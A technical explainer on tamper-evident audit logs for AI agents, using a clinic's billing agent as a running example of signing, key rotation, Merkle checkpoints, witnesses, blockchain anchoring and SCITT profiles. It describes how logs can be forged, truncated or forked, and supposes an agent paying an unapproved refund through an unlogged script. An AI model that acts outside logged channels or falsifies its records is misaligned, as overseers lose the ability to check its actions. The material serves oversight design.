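Nian and colleagues' scale has four levels, from 0 (no protection) to 3 (signed). At level 1 (append-only), nobody can delete or reorder entries, but the entries are not linked by hashes as they are at level 2. Only two of the approaches they surveyed offered any tamper-evident or cryptographically protected records. The scale is a rough guide because it ignores who controls the log. Someone can delete the last hour of entries from a level 3 log without causing a check to fail, whereas a level 1 store run by an independent company would block the deletion.

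### Who holds the private key

If the agent holds the key, anyone who can steer the agent may be able to get a false record signed. Moving the key to the harness, under an account the agent can't use, removes that risk. The clinic's administrators can still sign whatever they like, and so can the harness's supplier if it has access to the server. A gateway run by the clinic has the same weakness, but it receives the actual request to the payment processor, regardless of what the agent reported.

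*Proof of Execution* (2026) describes a design in which a gateway signs the decision to allow an action with one key, and a separate recorder seals the resulting record with another. Someone who stole only the gateway's key could not produce the seal. This protection depends on keeping the keys apart, because an administrator who controls both machines has both keys. The prototype's tests did not include attackers who can forge the signature or the seal.

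A hardware security module is a device that creates a private key internally and signs on request without releasing the key. An intruder on the clinic's server can't copy the key, but can have the module sign false records until the clinic locks the intruder out. With a copied key, the intruder could keep signing after that. The clinic itself can still use the module to sign a second version of record 417. Some modules keep a counter that only goes up. If each signature included the count, the second version's number would be out of sequence.

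### Replacing and revoking keys

A thief who has the key that signed record 417 can sign a version that shows $24, rebuild the links, and re-sign every later record with the same key. The altered log would pass all the checks. The thief cannot alter copies of the log that other people already hold, or use the signing key to decrypt any content.

Replacing the signing key regularly limits the damage from a stolen key. Suppose the clinic changes its key on the first of each month. It uses the October key to sign a record containing the November public key, signs everything after that with the November key, and destroys the October private key. A thief who breaks in on 20 November can forge records for November but not for October. Auditors will need the old public keys, with their dates, for as long as the clinic keeps the records. Sharif's format has a `key_rotation` event but defines no field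 for the new public key, so implementers would have to agree on one.

Revoking a key means announcing that it is no longer valid, which works well for new records but badly for old ones. If the clinic revokes the key on 20 November, the thief can still sign a false record and date it 12 November, 10:42:07, because the time is just another field in the record. The auditor would then have two versions of record 417, both with valid signatures and dates before the theft, and would need outside evidence that one of them existed before 20 November to choose between them.

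The clinic could also exploit this. If record 417 became embarrassing, the clinic could claim that someone had stolen its key and forged the record. A contract can reduce the temptation by making the clinic responsible for everything signed with its key until it reports a theft.

### Keys that change after every record

Replacing the key monthly leaves up to a month of records exposed. In the 1990s, cryptographers designed logs that replace the key far more often. Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey's 1999 design, which *EmLog* (2017) describes, uses message authentication codes and a hash chain.

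1. The harness and a trusted verifier agree on a secret starting key, K₁.
2. The harness computes a tag for record 1 from K₁ and the record's place in the hash chain.
3. It computes the next key by hashing the old one: K₂ = H(K₁).
4. It erases K₁.
5. It repeats this for every record, so that when it comes to record n it holds only Kₙ.

Suppose an intruder takes over the server just before the harness writes record 600. The intruder finds K₆₀₀ and can compute every later key. But changing the $240 in record 417 without detection requires K₄₁₇, and computing that from K₆₀₀ would mean running the hash function backwards 183 times. The verifier still has K₁, so it can compute K₄₁₇ and detect an edit. Cryptographers call this protection of earlier records forward integrity.

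Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee formally defined forward integrity in 1997. Their scheme changes the key at fixed intervals instead of after each record. This requires fewer key changes, but an intruder can forge any record from the current interval. With hourly keys, someone who broke in at 10:55 could rewrite record 417 from 10:42.

Neither scheme protects records written after the break-in. With K₆₀₀, the intruder can write false records from 600 onwards with valid tags. Bindschaedler and colleagues accept the same limit for their recorder. The clinic also has to find out when the break-in happened. If its estimate is wrong, it will trust forged records or throw away good ones. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (2025) notes that earlier systems only detect that someone altered the log. It adds a way to extract the intact entries, which would recover the 599 good records.

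Checking gets slower as the log grows. *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (2026) notes that the verifier has to derive every key in sequence to check one entry. For record 417 that takes 416 hashes, which is trivial, but on small devices with very long logs, deriving and managing the keys can become a burden.

The bigger problem in a dispute is that whoever holds K₁ can forge the whole log. If the verifier is the clinic's own compliance department, the scheme stops outside intruders but not the clinic itself. Forward-secure signatures remove the shared secret by using a private key that changes over time and a single public key that verifies every signature. Ross Anderson proposed the idea in a 1997 lecture, and Bellare and Sara Miner formalised it in 1999. *FROG* (2022) proposes a version intended to resist quantum computers.

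The clinic could get much the same effect with ordinary signatures. Each midnight it would create 24 key pairs, one for each hour, and sign the list of public keys with a long-term key that it keeps offline. It would then destroy each private key at the end of its hour. But forward security always depends on destroying the old keys. An operator that keeps a backup of K₁ can rewrite the log at any time, and an auditor cannot check that no backup exists.

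*Secure Logging with Security against Adaptive Crash Attack* (2019) explains that forward integrity alone does not expose records missing from the end of a log. One remedy is a running tag that combines the tags of all records so far and overwrites its previous value. To cut the log back to record 1,000, an intruder would need the running tag from that point, which the harness has already overwritten. The intruder can still delete recent entries and make the damage look like a crash. Elaborate schemes also have their own risks. *EmLog* recounts how Gunnar Hartung recovered secret keys and forged logs in LogFAS and in two variants of FssAgg, which were designed to keep the tags compact.

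### Signing one root for many records

Signing is fast enough that speed gives the clinic little reason to sign fewer records. *Controlled Autonomy for Agentic AI* (2026) measured a median of 0.023 milliseconds to sign a message with Ed25519, a widely used signature scheme, and 0.067 milliseconds to check the signature. At that rate, the clinic could sign its 1,024 daily records in 24 milliseconds. *Authenticated Workflows* (2026) measured about 0.1 milliseconds for a signature with ECDSA P-256, the scheme in Sharif's format. Sharif estimates one to two milliseconds, which would still add up to at most about two seconds a day.

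Signature size matters more once signatures have to resist quantum computers. A large enough quantum computer could work out an Ed25519 or ECDSA private key from the public key. NIST has standardised replacements with far larger signatures, including ML-DSA, which relies on hard problems about grids of points called lattices, and SLH-DSA, which relies only on hash functions.

| Scheme | One signature | 1,024 signatures |
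|---|---|---|
| Ed25519 or ECDSA P-256 | 64 bytes | 66 kB |
| ML-DSA-44 | 2,420 bytes | 2.5 MB |
| ML-DSA-65 | 3,309 bytes | 3.4 MB |
| SLH-DSA-128s | 7,856 bytes | 8.0 MB |

For the clinic, 2.5 megabytes a day is still manageable. *Post-Quantum-Resilient Audit Evidence for Long-Lived Regulated Systems* (2025) describes a platform for clinical and pharmaceutical AI whose log may reach 100 million records over several years. With ML-DSA-65, each record and its signature take up 3.6 kilobytes, so the full log would need 360 gigabytes. The paper also lists SLH-DSA-128s at five signatures a second. Signing the clinic's daily records at that rate would take almost three and a half minutes.

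Alternatively, the clinic can build a Merkle tree over the day's records and sign only the root. One ML-DSA-44 signature of 2,420 bytes then covers all 1,024 records. To prove that record 417 is among them, the clinic sends that signature and a 320-byte inclusion proof, a total of 2,740 bytes. This is slightly more than a separate signature on record 417 would take, but the tree saves storage and reduces the work of checking many records at once. With Ed25519, the proof for a single record takes 384 bytes, six times the size of a separate 64-byte signature.

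Signing once a day also leaves records unprotected for hours. The clinic writes record 417 at 10:42 and signs the root at midnight. An intruder who changed the refund at 15:00 could rebuild the unsigned chain, and the midnight signature would then certify the false version. The clinic could sensibly sign each record at once with Ed25519 and sign a root with ML-DSA every hour. The small Ed25519 signatures would protect recent records, and the larger ML-DSA signatures would protect older ones even if someone broke Ed25519.

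### Attacks that AI models found in 2026

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a quantum-resistant signature scheme that NIST is still considering. According to SC Media's *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES* (2026), the attack recovered a key for HAWK-256, a version meant as a challenge for codebreakers, in about 3 hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server. The attack does not extend to NIST's other signature candidates or to lattice cryptography in general.

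A result announced on 30 November concerns ML-DSA more directly. Inquisitr's *Anthropic says Claude models found theoretical attack on post-quantum encryption* (2026) reports that unreleased Claude models found a theoretical method of attacking the lattice problems behind it. Anthropic tested whether the method threatened widely deployed schemes and found that it did not. An MIT cryptographer said the attack would need quantum computers "larger than the Earth". The result favours adding an SLH-DSA signature to the roots of logs that must last for decades, though it is no reason to avoid ML-DSA. For the clinic, one SLH-DSA signature a day takes up less than eight kilobytes.

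On 2 December, the US National Security Agency told operators of National Security Systems to speed up their move to quantum-resistant cryptography immediately, according to Inquisitr's *OpenAI and Anthropic advance own cryptography deadlines after finding math weaknesses* (2026). Three days later, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in a joint statement that their unreleased models had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics of some older cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. They will not publish their methods and plan to switch their own systems by mid-2027, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*.

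Google announced in *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) that from 15 March 2027 the browser will stop trusting certificate authorities' keys that use ECDSA P-256. It also urges website operators to stop using P-256 for their own keys. P-256 is the only signature scheme in Sharif's format, so a clinic that adopted the draft unchanged would start with a scheme that Chrome is abandoning.

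It is unclear whether Ed25519, which uses a different elliptic curve of about the same size as P-256, has the same problem. Google would like replacement certificates to meet CNSA 1.0, an older NSA list that allows a larger curve, P-384. This may suggest that the problem is the curve's size, in which case Ed25519 is also affected. If the flaw is specific to P-256, Ed25519 is unaffected.

Breaking a signature scheme endangers old records as well as new ones. Someone who could compute the clinic's private key in 2030 could sign a false record 417 and date it 2026. The clinic can prepare by signing its existing roots again with ML-DSA while the old signatures can still be trusted. Three years of daily logs have 1,095 roots, but the clinic can combine them in a Merkle tree and sign only that tree's root.

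### Measured costs and tampering tests

Nian and colleagues report a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds over 1,000 calls through Aegis, a gateway that keeps a hash-chained log signed with Ed25519. The delay exceeded 14.7 milliseconds for one call in 20 and 23.1 milliseconds for one in 100. Most of the delay is probably not due to cryptography, because it also includes a network request, a search of the arguments for signs of danger and a policy check. An Ed25519 signature at the speed measured in *Controlled Autonomy for Agentic AI* would account for about 0.3% of the median delay.

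Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a curated set, but it also wrongly flagged six of 500 harmless calls (1.2%). At that rate the clinic would see about 12 false alarms a day, and dealing with them would take far more time than the signatures.

*Proof of Execution* adds about 2.7 milliseconds per action, of which the gateway's decision takes 1.1 and the recorder's seal 0.8. In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, all the checks on a request with one tool call took about 0.17 milliseconds on a laptop. The systems do different amounts of work, so their delays are not directly comparable. Both delays are short compared with a model call, which usually takes seconds.

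Bindschaedler and colleagues measured their *Agent Flight Recorder* one layer at a time. They generated artificial logs of up to 10,000 events, with eight kinds of tool call, and repeated each measurement 30 times on one computer.

| Layers | Median time per event | Slowest 1% took at least | Bytes per event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain JSON log | 20.3 µs | 31 µs | 272 |
| Eight-field record in CBOR | 6.0 µs | 10 µs | 476 |
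| With hash chain | 48.2 µs | 77 µs | 477 |
| With a Merkle tree per 100 events | 48.8 µs | 4.1 ms | 512 |
| With roots prepared for an outside ledger | 47.6 µs | 30 ms | 512 |

The full system takes about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes to record each event, which is about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes more than a plain log. Events that complete a batch of 100 are the slowest, because the recorder must then build the tree and, in the last row, sign a transaction. Bindschaedler and colleagues also replayed five real runs of a coding agent, with 38 events in total. In those runs, the full system took about 14 microseconds more per event than a plain log, but the runs contained no approvals or delegations, the events that matter most for the clinic.

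In tampering tests, the chain alone caught every reordering and 90% of edits and deletions, missing only those to the final event. With Merkle batches added, the recorder caught all three kinds of tampering every time. Neither layer caught a forked log, because detecting one requires a root held externally. There were no false alarms.

The 100% result depends on limits to what the attacker could change. The checker caught the edited final event because its hash no longer matched the one stored when the batch closed. An attacker who could rewrite that stored hash could rebuild the tree and the roots as easily as an unsigned chain. Bindschaedler and colleagues assume that at least one thing survives the break-in: the roots stored outside the system, the verifiers' keys, or a copy of the log on another machine. The log's length also helped, since its 10,000 events filled exactly 100 batches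 and left none open. If the clinic closed a batch every 100 records, its last 24 records of the day would be in an open batch with no root until someone closed it.

When the number of events in a batch is not a power of two, the recorder's tree repeats the last event to fill the gap, so a batch that ends with one $240 refund can have the same root as a batch that ends with the same refund twice. Bitcoin's developers fixed a similar flaw in 2012. An auditor who checks sequence numbers would notice the duplicate refund record, because it would have the same number as the original.

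An auditor cannot tell from the record numbers that a log's last 24 records are missing, because the remaining numbers have no gap. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that detecting this kind of deletion after a break-in requires a copy on another machine.

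## Lodging checkpoints with an outside party

A copy of the log on another machine would reveal that the 24 records were missing, but whoever ran that machine would also hold every patient's account number. The clinic can instead give an outsider a checkpoint, which is a signed statement of the log's length and root at a given time. A checkpoint is a few hundred bytes however long the log grows, and it contains none of the records. With it, the outsider can detect missing records but can't restore them.

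### What the clinic can do with its own key

The clinic holds the signing key, so it can change the $240 to $24 and sign the last 608 records again, just as the thief in the previous section could. With Ed25519, signing them would take about 14 milliseconds. The clinic can also cut the log off after record 417 and sign a new closing record, or keep two versions of the log and show each to a different person, which is called equivocation.

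All of these logs pass every signature and link check. In *The Checkpointed Local Log (CLL)*, an individual draft submitted to the IETF in August, Mih (2026) writes that someone examining such a collection of signed records "cannot distinguish an honest archive from a curated one".

### Proving that the log has only grown

Suppose the clinic signs a checkpoint every hour and sends it to its insurer. The table shows two of these checkpoints in roughly Mih's format, with invented roots.

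| Field | 11:00 checkpoint | Noon checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Records in the log | 448 | 512 |
| Root | 7a1c… | 52fe… |
| Records at the previous checkpoint | 320 | 448 |
| Previous root | c08d… | 7a1c… |
| Longest gap between checkpoints | 3,600 seconds | 3,600 seconds |

The last field commits the clinic to a schedule. If no checkpoint arrives by one o'clock, the insurer knows that something is wrong.

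Crosby and Wallach argued in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009) that whoever keeps a log should have to prove to auditors that a given event is still in the log and that the log is consistent with its earlier versions.

In a dispute over record 417, the clinic gives the auditor the record and an inclusion proof of eight hashes, totaling 256 bytes. The auditor computes a root from the record and the hashes and compares it with the 11:00 checkpoint that the insurer kept. If the two match, record 417 existed in exactly this form by 11:00.

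A consistency proof covers the second. Let N(x, y) be the hash of two neighbouring nodes, and let A cover records 1–256, B records 257–384, C records 385–448 and D records 449–512. Then:

11:00 root = N(A, N(B, C))

noon root = N(A, N(B, N(C, D)))

The clinic supplies the four hashes, 128 bytes in total. The insurer puts A, B and C into the first formula and all four into the second, and checks both results against the checkpoints it holds. If the clinic had changed the refund at 11:30, C would have changed too. The old C would give only the 11:00 root and the new C only the noon root, so the clinic could pass both checks only by finding a hash collision.

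Crosby and Wallach reported processing rates of more than 1,750 events and 8,000 audits a second on the hardware of the time, so computing power is no obstacle for a clinic with 1,024 records a day.

Certificate Transparency uses the same proofs for its public logs of website certificates, where anyone can look for certificates that an authority should not have issued. Laurie and colleagues added a request that returns an inclusion proof and the matching consistency proof. This helps an auditor who holds only an old root, because the first proof shows that the certificate is in the current log and the second shows that the current log extends the log that had the old root.

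### Catching two conflicting logs

Suppose the clinic keeps two versions of Thursday's log. It shows the insurer version X, which has the $240 refund, and shows a regulator version Y, where record 417 lists $24 and the clinic has rebuilt everything after it.

| Time | Records | Root in version X | Root in version Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | 320 | c08d… | c08d… |
| 11:00 | 448 | 7a1c… | e93b… |
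| Noon | 512 | 52fe… | 1d60… |

The 10:00 roots agree because the agent had not yet paid the refund. If the insurer and the regulator compare their 11:00 checkpoints, they will find two different roots for the same log at the same length, both signed by the clinic. Anyone can check the two signed roots, and neither the insurer nor the regulator could have forged them. The clinic could dispute this evidence only by claiming that someone stole its key.

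If the insurer kept only the 11:00 checkpoint and the regulator only the noon one, the different roots would prove nothing, because the log had grown in between. They would have to ask the clinic for a consistency proof from 7a1c… to 1d60…, which it couldn't produce. This failure would be weaker evidence than two contradictory signatures, since an honest clinic that had lost its files couldn't produce the proof either.

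Both methods require the insurer and the regulator to talk to each other, which a witness makes unnecessary. A witness is an outside party that stores the last checkpoint it accepted for each log and countersigns a new one only if the new one extends it. The regulator can then refuse any checkpoint that lacks the witness's countersignature.

The witness has to compare the previous root given in each new checkpoint with the root it last accepted itself. Version Y's noon checkpoint gives e93b… as the previous root, and the clinic can supply a valid consistency proof from e93b… to 1d60…. Only a witness that had itself accepted 7a1c… at 11:00 would notice the switch. Mih therefore requires witnesses to make this comparison, refuse the checkpoint if it fails, and treat the failure as evidence that someone altered the log, "never as an error to be retried".

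A clinic could still send version X to one witness and version Y to another. Auditors can make this harder by agreeing on a list of n witnesses and requiring countersignatures from at least t of them. Two conflicting checkpoints would then have at least this many witnesses in common:

2t − n

An honest witness never signs two conflicting checkpoints. To get both signed, the clinic would need at least one dishonest witness if three of five signatures are required, and at least three if four are required. However, requiring four signatures leaves the clinic without a valid checkpoint whenever two witnesses are offline.

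Witnesses also help with the stolen key from the previous section. The thief can still backdate a false record 417 to 12 November, but can't make it match the root that the witness accepted that day. For the same reason, the clinic can't disown the genuine record by claiming a thief wrote it. Mih advises witnesses to keep every checkpoint, because the latest one alone would not settle such a dispute.

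Lodging checkpoints does not protect records written since the last one. According to Mih, the time available for backdating is the interval between checkpoints plus the witness's delay, so at 11:59 the clinic could still invent a record and date it 11:01. A witness also cannot tell whether the clinic runs a second log under another name. The insurance contract would have to name the log that counts, and even then the agent may have taken actions that were never recorded in it.

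### Four places to lodge a checkpoint

A counterparty, such as the insurer or the payment processor, can file the clinic's hourly emails. This costs almost nothing and takes seconds. Neither company can forge a checkpoint, because it lacks the clinic's key, but either could lose one by accident or discard one to suit its own interests. The clinic should therefore ask for a signed acknowledgement each time. Mih (2026), in *An Agent Action Capsule Profile for SCITT*, plans a similar exchange for single actions that gives each side proof of what the other committed to.

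A **timestamping authority** signs hashes together with the time. Under RFC 3161, the internet standard for such services, the clinic sends a hash of its checkpoint, and the authority returns a signed token with the time from its own clock, usually within a second or so. EU law presumes that the time on a token from an officially qualified authority is accurate. But the authority signs any hash it receives and does not compare one with the next, so the clinic could have both 11:00 checkpoints stamped and decide later which to show. It would have to plan this in advance, because a version invented after a complaint would have a late timestamp.

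**A transparency log with witnesses.** A third party runs an append-only log for many customers, and witnesses countersign the log's own checkpoints. The clinic can enter its hourly checkpoints or every record. Mih's log draft favours checkpoints because they keep the records private and because producers with thousands of records a day will not accept the cost and delay of registering each one. Cost seems a weak reason at the clinic's volume, but the privacy argument is sound. Encryption can also keep entries private. In *Notarized Agents* (2026), each service that an agent calls signs a receipt, encrypts it so that only the agent's owner can read it, and publishes it to a witnessed log.

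Transparency logs are slower than timestamps. In *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (SCITT) Reference APIs*, a draft interface for such logs, Birkholz, Geater and Delignat-Lavaud (2026) warn that an entry may take "many seconds or longer" to become final. They also warn that auditors may be unable to check old receipts if the log's operator stops publishing its old public keys. The clinic should therefore save the keys along with the receipts.

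A public blockchain is a ledger that many computers maintain jointly, so no single company can rewrite it. Bindschaedler and colleagues write the root of each batch of records to such a ledger, along with a pointer to the previous root, and call this anchoring. The ledger adds the time, the batch number and the sender's address. To test whether anchoring exposes a forked log, they anchored one version, created forks at ten different points, and compared the forks' roots with the anchored ones. None of the ten forks matched. The hash function guarantees this result, provided that the auditor knows which anchors to check.

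### What anchoring costs

Ethereum, the best-known blockchain for such uses, charges for computation in units called gas. Bindschaedler and colleagues sent 100 anchors to a test version of Base, a cheaper second-layer chain that settles its transactions on Ethereum. Each used 91,800 units of gas on average. They then projected the cost:

cost = number of anchors × gas per anchor × price of gas × price of ether

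Recording 100,000 events in batches of 100 would take 1,000 anchors, which would cost $6,885 on Ethereum and $2.30 on a second-layer chain. This estimate assumes a price of $2,500 for one ether, Ethereum's currency. It also assumes that a unit of gas costs 30 billionths of an ether on Ethereum and 0.01 billionths on the second-layer chain.

| Events per batch | Exposed window at one event a second | Ethereum | Second-layer chain |
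|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $68,850 | $22.95 |
| 50 | 50 seconds | $13,770 | $4.59 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $6,885 | $2.30 |
| 500 | 500 seconds | $1,377 | $0.46 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 seconds | $689 | $0.23 |

The exposed window is the time when an intruder can still alter records not yet anchored. The 3,000-fold difference between the two chains comes entirely from the assumed gas prices, which change constantly. The projection also omits the separate fee Base charges for publishing its data on Ethereum.

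The clinic's agent produces far fewer than one event a second. Its 1,024 records are on average 84 seconds apart, so a batch of 100 would take about two hours and 20 minutes to fill, and the window would be just as long. The clinic would do better to anchor at fixed time intervals. At the projected prices, anchoring every hour would cost about $20 a year on the second layer and about $60,000 on Ethereum.

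### Does only a blockchain avoid prior agreement?

In the checking procedure that Bindschaedler and colleagues describe, the auditor must know which contract (the small program on the blockchain that stores the roots) and which sender's address belong to the clinic, and the clinic has to publish both by some other route, such as a signed notice. This weakens their claim that a blockchain is the only one of these places that works when the parties have not agreed beforehand on whom to trust.

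Because new addresses are free, a clinic could anchor version X from one address and version Y from another, then name whichever address suited it once the dispute began. If both versions came from the same address, the earlier anchor would count and the later one would be evidence of cheating. The insurer therefore has to know the clinic's address before any dispute begins. Bindschaedler and colleagues also acknowledge that the parties need an arrangement for getting the records, proofs and decryption keys, because the chain stores none of them.

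The remaining advantage is narrower. The parties need not choose a company in advance, and the anchors survive if the clinic goes bankrupt. Timestamping offers some of this advantage too, because a judge may well accept a token from a reputable timestamping authority that neither side had agreed on. Bindschaedler and colleagues did not test their system against timestamps or signed digests. They accept that a transparency log or a timestamping authority may be cheaper and simpler where the parties have already agreed on an auditor.

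| Place | Whom one must trust | Cost | Delay | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterparty | The insurer or processor, to keep the checkpoints and not collude | Almost nothing | Seconds | It loses the checkpoints or hides them |
| Timestamping authority | The authority's clock and key | Usually low | About a second | It stamps two conflicting logs |
| Transparency log with witnesses | The log's operator and the witnesses, not to collude | Low | Seconds or longer | The log closes or its old keys disappear |
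| Public blockchain | The chain, to keep running and not reverse entries | Projected $0.0023 per anchor on a second layer, $6.89 on Ethereum | Seconds to minutes | The clinic uses a second address, or delays its anchors |

The clinic already has contracts with an insurer and a payment processor. It would probably do best to send hourly checkpoints to both, have both check each new checkpoint against the previous one, and buy one timestamp a day. A blockchain makes more sense for agents that deal with strangers.

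### The SCITT architecture

An insurer with hundreds of clients can't handle a different checkpoint format for each. In June 2026, the IETF published a common architecture called SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust) as RFC 9943, *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026). It is mainly meant for software, so that buyers can trace who built and tested a program, but it can carry other signed statements too.

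SCITT has three main roles. An issuer signs a statement, a transparency service enters it in an append-only log, and a relying party, such as an auditor, checks it later. Registration takes five steps:

1. The sender identifies itself to the service.
2. The service checks the issuer's signature.
3. It applies its registration policy, which it must also publish in the log.
4. It adds the statement to the log.
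5. It returns a receipt, which is a signed inclusion proof.

An example receipt in the RFC covers the last of eight statements and contains three hashes. Anyone with the service's public key can check a receipt offline. The statement can be a hash, so the clinic would not need to send the service any patient data. Issuers can still withhold statements, so Birkholz and colleagues warn relying parties not to accept a statement without a receipt from a service they trust.

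The RFC requires the service's log to be free of forks but does not prescribe how, so a service may use special hardware, agreement among several computers, or cryptographic evidence. Microsoft runs a SCITT service for signed software inside secure enclaves, which are hardware-isolated areas of a computer whose contents the machine's owner is not meant to read or alter. Even so, Microsoft warns that a malicious operator could restart the ledger from an earlier point, as if recovering from a breakdown, and drop everything after it. It advises checking that old receipts still match the new ledger, which works only if customers have kept them.

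### A draft profile for agent actions

*AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026) adapts the SCITT architecture to records of AI agents. The operator is the issuer, an independent "evidence custodian" runs the transparency service, and the relying party is an auditor, regulator, insurer or business partner. Every payment, contract, access to regulated data or similarly consequential action must produce exactly one record. A payment record must also note at least one redacted field.

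The custodian keeps a hash chain for each agent:

content hash = SHA-256(content of the record)

chain hash = SHA-256(content hash ‖ previous chain hash ‖ time of the action ‖ agent's name)

The two hashes take up 32 bytes each and the time eight. A four-byte length comes before the agent's name, so no two sets of values can run together into the same string. For an agent named `billing-agent`, the chain hash covers exactly 89 bytes. All these values are in a signed header, which lets an auditor check the chain without opening the records. Verification has four steps:

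1. Hash the content and compare the result with the content hash in the header.
2. Recompute the chain hash from the values in the header.
3. Check the operator's signature.
4. Check that the record's sequence number is one higher than the previous record's.

The steps as written don't compare the "previous chain hash" in record 417's header with the chain hash of record 416. The custodian must make that comparison before admitting a record, but an auditor who doesn't want to depend on the custodian should repeat it. The custodian must also reject records that the clinic captured more than 300 seconds before submitting them, which limits backdating of the capture time to about five minutes.

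For each record it admits, the custodian signs a receipt with the record's identifier, chain hash, sequence number and time of admission. Emirdag overstates the value of the chain hash in saying that it gives the same structural guarantee as an inclusion proof from a Merkle tree. To connect the receipt for record 417 with the last chain hash of the day, an auditor would need the content hash and time of all 607 later records. At 40 bytes each, that is about 24 kilobytes, compared with 320 bytes for the Merkle proof. The auditor would also learn when the agent took each of those 607 actions. Emirdag leaves the standard SCITT receipt format to a later revision.

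If the operator and the custodian collude, they can invent, suppress or change records without being noticed by anyone who relies only on that custodian's receipts. In the draft, Emirdag calls this "the fundamental limitation of any two-party evidence system". The risk is realistic because the operator will often be the custodian's paying customer. Sending the custodian's own checkpoints to independent witnesses would stop the two from altering past records later, but they could still agree on a false record before anyone else saw a checkpoint.

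Emirdag's draft expired on 15 October 2026 at version 00, apparently without a successor. It required ECDSA P-256 signatures and left quantum-resistant ones to a future revision. *A SCITT Profile for AI-Agent Action Receipts* (Toraman, 2026) proposed another format in June. It is also a hash chain of signed records that operators can register with any SCITT service.

The most active rival is Mih's *Agent Action Capsule*, which reached version 06 on 24 November. It covers blocked and refused actions as well as completed ones, and registers only a 32-byte identifier for each. It also separates "self-attested" records from "anchored" ones, and a checker may report a record as anchored only after verifying its receipt. Mih's company runs a public transparency service for these identifiers. The clinic could treat that service as independent, but Mih's company could not treat it as independent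 for its own agents, because under Mih's log draft a witness run by the log's owner does not count. All three profiles are individual submissions, and Mih's cites about ten related drafts by other people, so the clinic should keep its records in a form it can convert.

### What checkpoints reveal about activity

Checkpoints contain no patient data, but anyone who sees the clinic's can work out how many actions its agent took between them. The log grew from 320 to 448 records between 10:00 and 11:00 and to 512 by noon, so the agent took 128 actions in the first hour and 64 in the second. Over a few months, a competitor could estimate how busy the clinic is and spot its outages. A sudden jump might reveal a wave of refunds before the clinic had told anyone about a billing error. Emirdag's headers reveal more, because they contain the agent's name and the time of every action. The draft advises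 custodians to restrict access to them as strictly as to the records themselves.

How much a checkpoint reveals depends on where and when it is lodged. A timestamping authority receives only a hash, which doesn't reveal the log's length. If a clinic anchored a checkpoint on a blockchain after every 100 records, anyone could see each time it had written another 100, whereas an hourly anchor would show little more than that the recorder was running. Witnesses need the log's length to check that the log has only grown, so the clinic should send them its checkpoints privately.

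Mih also allows operators to hide the true count with dummy entries but does not define how. If the clinic padded each hour's entries to 150, its log would grow by 3,600 entries a day whatever the agent did. The 2,576 daily dummies would add only about 82 kilobytes of hashes. But the clinic could pass off an embarrassing refund as a dummy. To prevent this, each dummy should be a commitment to the word "padding", and the clinic should have to open that commitment if an auditor asks.

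## Finding actions that were never recorded or were recorded falsely

A checkpoint covers only the records that the harness wrote. Suppose that on the same Thursday the billing agent also pays a $310 refund through the old, unlogged payment script, and no supervisor approves it. The log would still match the insurer's checkpoint. It would also match if the harness had recorded a refund as "paid" when the bank had refused it.

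### Why a log cannot prove that it is complete

Zhao and colleagues prove that the log alone can't reveal such a refund, using a simple model in which the agent and the team that runs it write and sign their own records. They may leave out an action but never invent one. Independent writers, such as a payment processor, accurately record whatever passes through them. A checking rule is sound if it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when the claim is false.

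Take the claim that a supervisor approved every refund above $200, and compare two possible histories of that Thursday.

| | History 1 | History 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds through the harness | All approved | The same refunds, all approved |
| $310 refund through the old script | Never happened | Happened without approval |
| Log, signatures and checkpoint | Identical | Identical |
| The claim | True | False |

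A rule that reads only the log gets the same input in both histories, so it must return the same verdict. That verdict has to be "undecidable", because "supported" would be wrong in the second history and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first. Any history could include a refund that the log omits, so no sound rule that reads only the clinic's own records can return "supported". Outside checkpoints do not change this, because the clinic computes them from the same records.

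An auditor can still disprove the claim by finding one refund that a complete approval log does not cover, but the clinic's records can't prove that the claim is true.

The assumption that nobody invents records favors operators. Without that assumption, the proof that the log can't support the claim would still hold, but an unapproved refund that appeared only in the clinic's log might never have happened.

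### Three emails in the log and four at the gateway

Zhao and colleagues illustrate the problem with an invented firm whose agent emails documents to people outside the firm. Company policy requires a person to approve the recipient and attachment before each email is sent. The agent's March log is signed and hash-chained and passes every check. It lists three external emails with attachments, but the firm's mail gateway, which every external email must pass through, lists four from the agent's account.

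The agent may have sent the fourth email by a route that its harness doesn't log, or the log may have lost the entry. A member of staff may instead have sent it from the same account. The authorization server has no approval for the email, but the policy covers only the agent's emails, and nothing shows that the agent sent this one. The verdict is therefore undecidable until another record identifies the sender, such as the name of the program that connected to the gateway. The firm could have avoided this problem by giving the agent an account that nobody else could use.

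The claim about March still fails because the agent's own entry and the gateway's record both show that the agent sent one of the other emails, and the server's complete log contains no approval for it.

### A gap in a commercial product

Microsoft 365 Copilot had a comparable fault in 2025. According to Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won't Tell You*, Copilot sometimes opened a file and passed on its contents while the audit log showed no access to that file. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) explains that Microsoft's system did write an audit event for the conversation but left out the file's name. Microsoft has since fixed this.

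Nian and colleagues would count a missing log entry and an incomplete one as different failures. Their "action coverage rate" measures whether an action appears in the log, and their "record fidelity" measures whether its entry has enough fields to reconstruct what happened. Copilot's log recorded the access but lacked the field identifying the file. An investigator looking for everyone who had read that file would have missed the access whether the whole entry or only that field was missing.

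### Testing who can detect a false record

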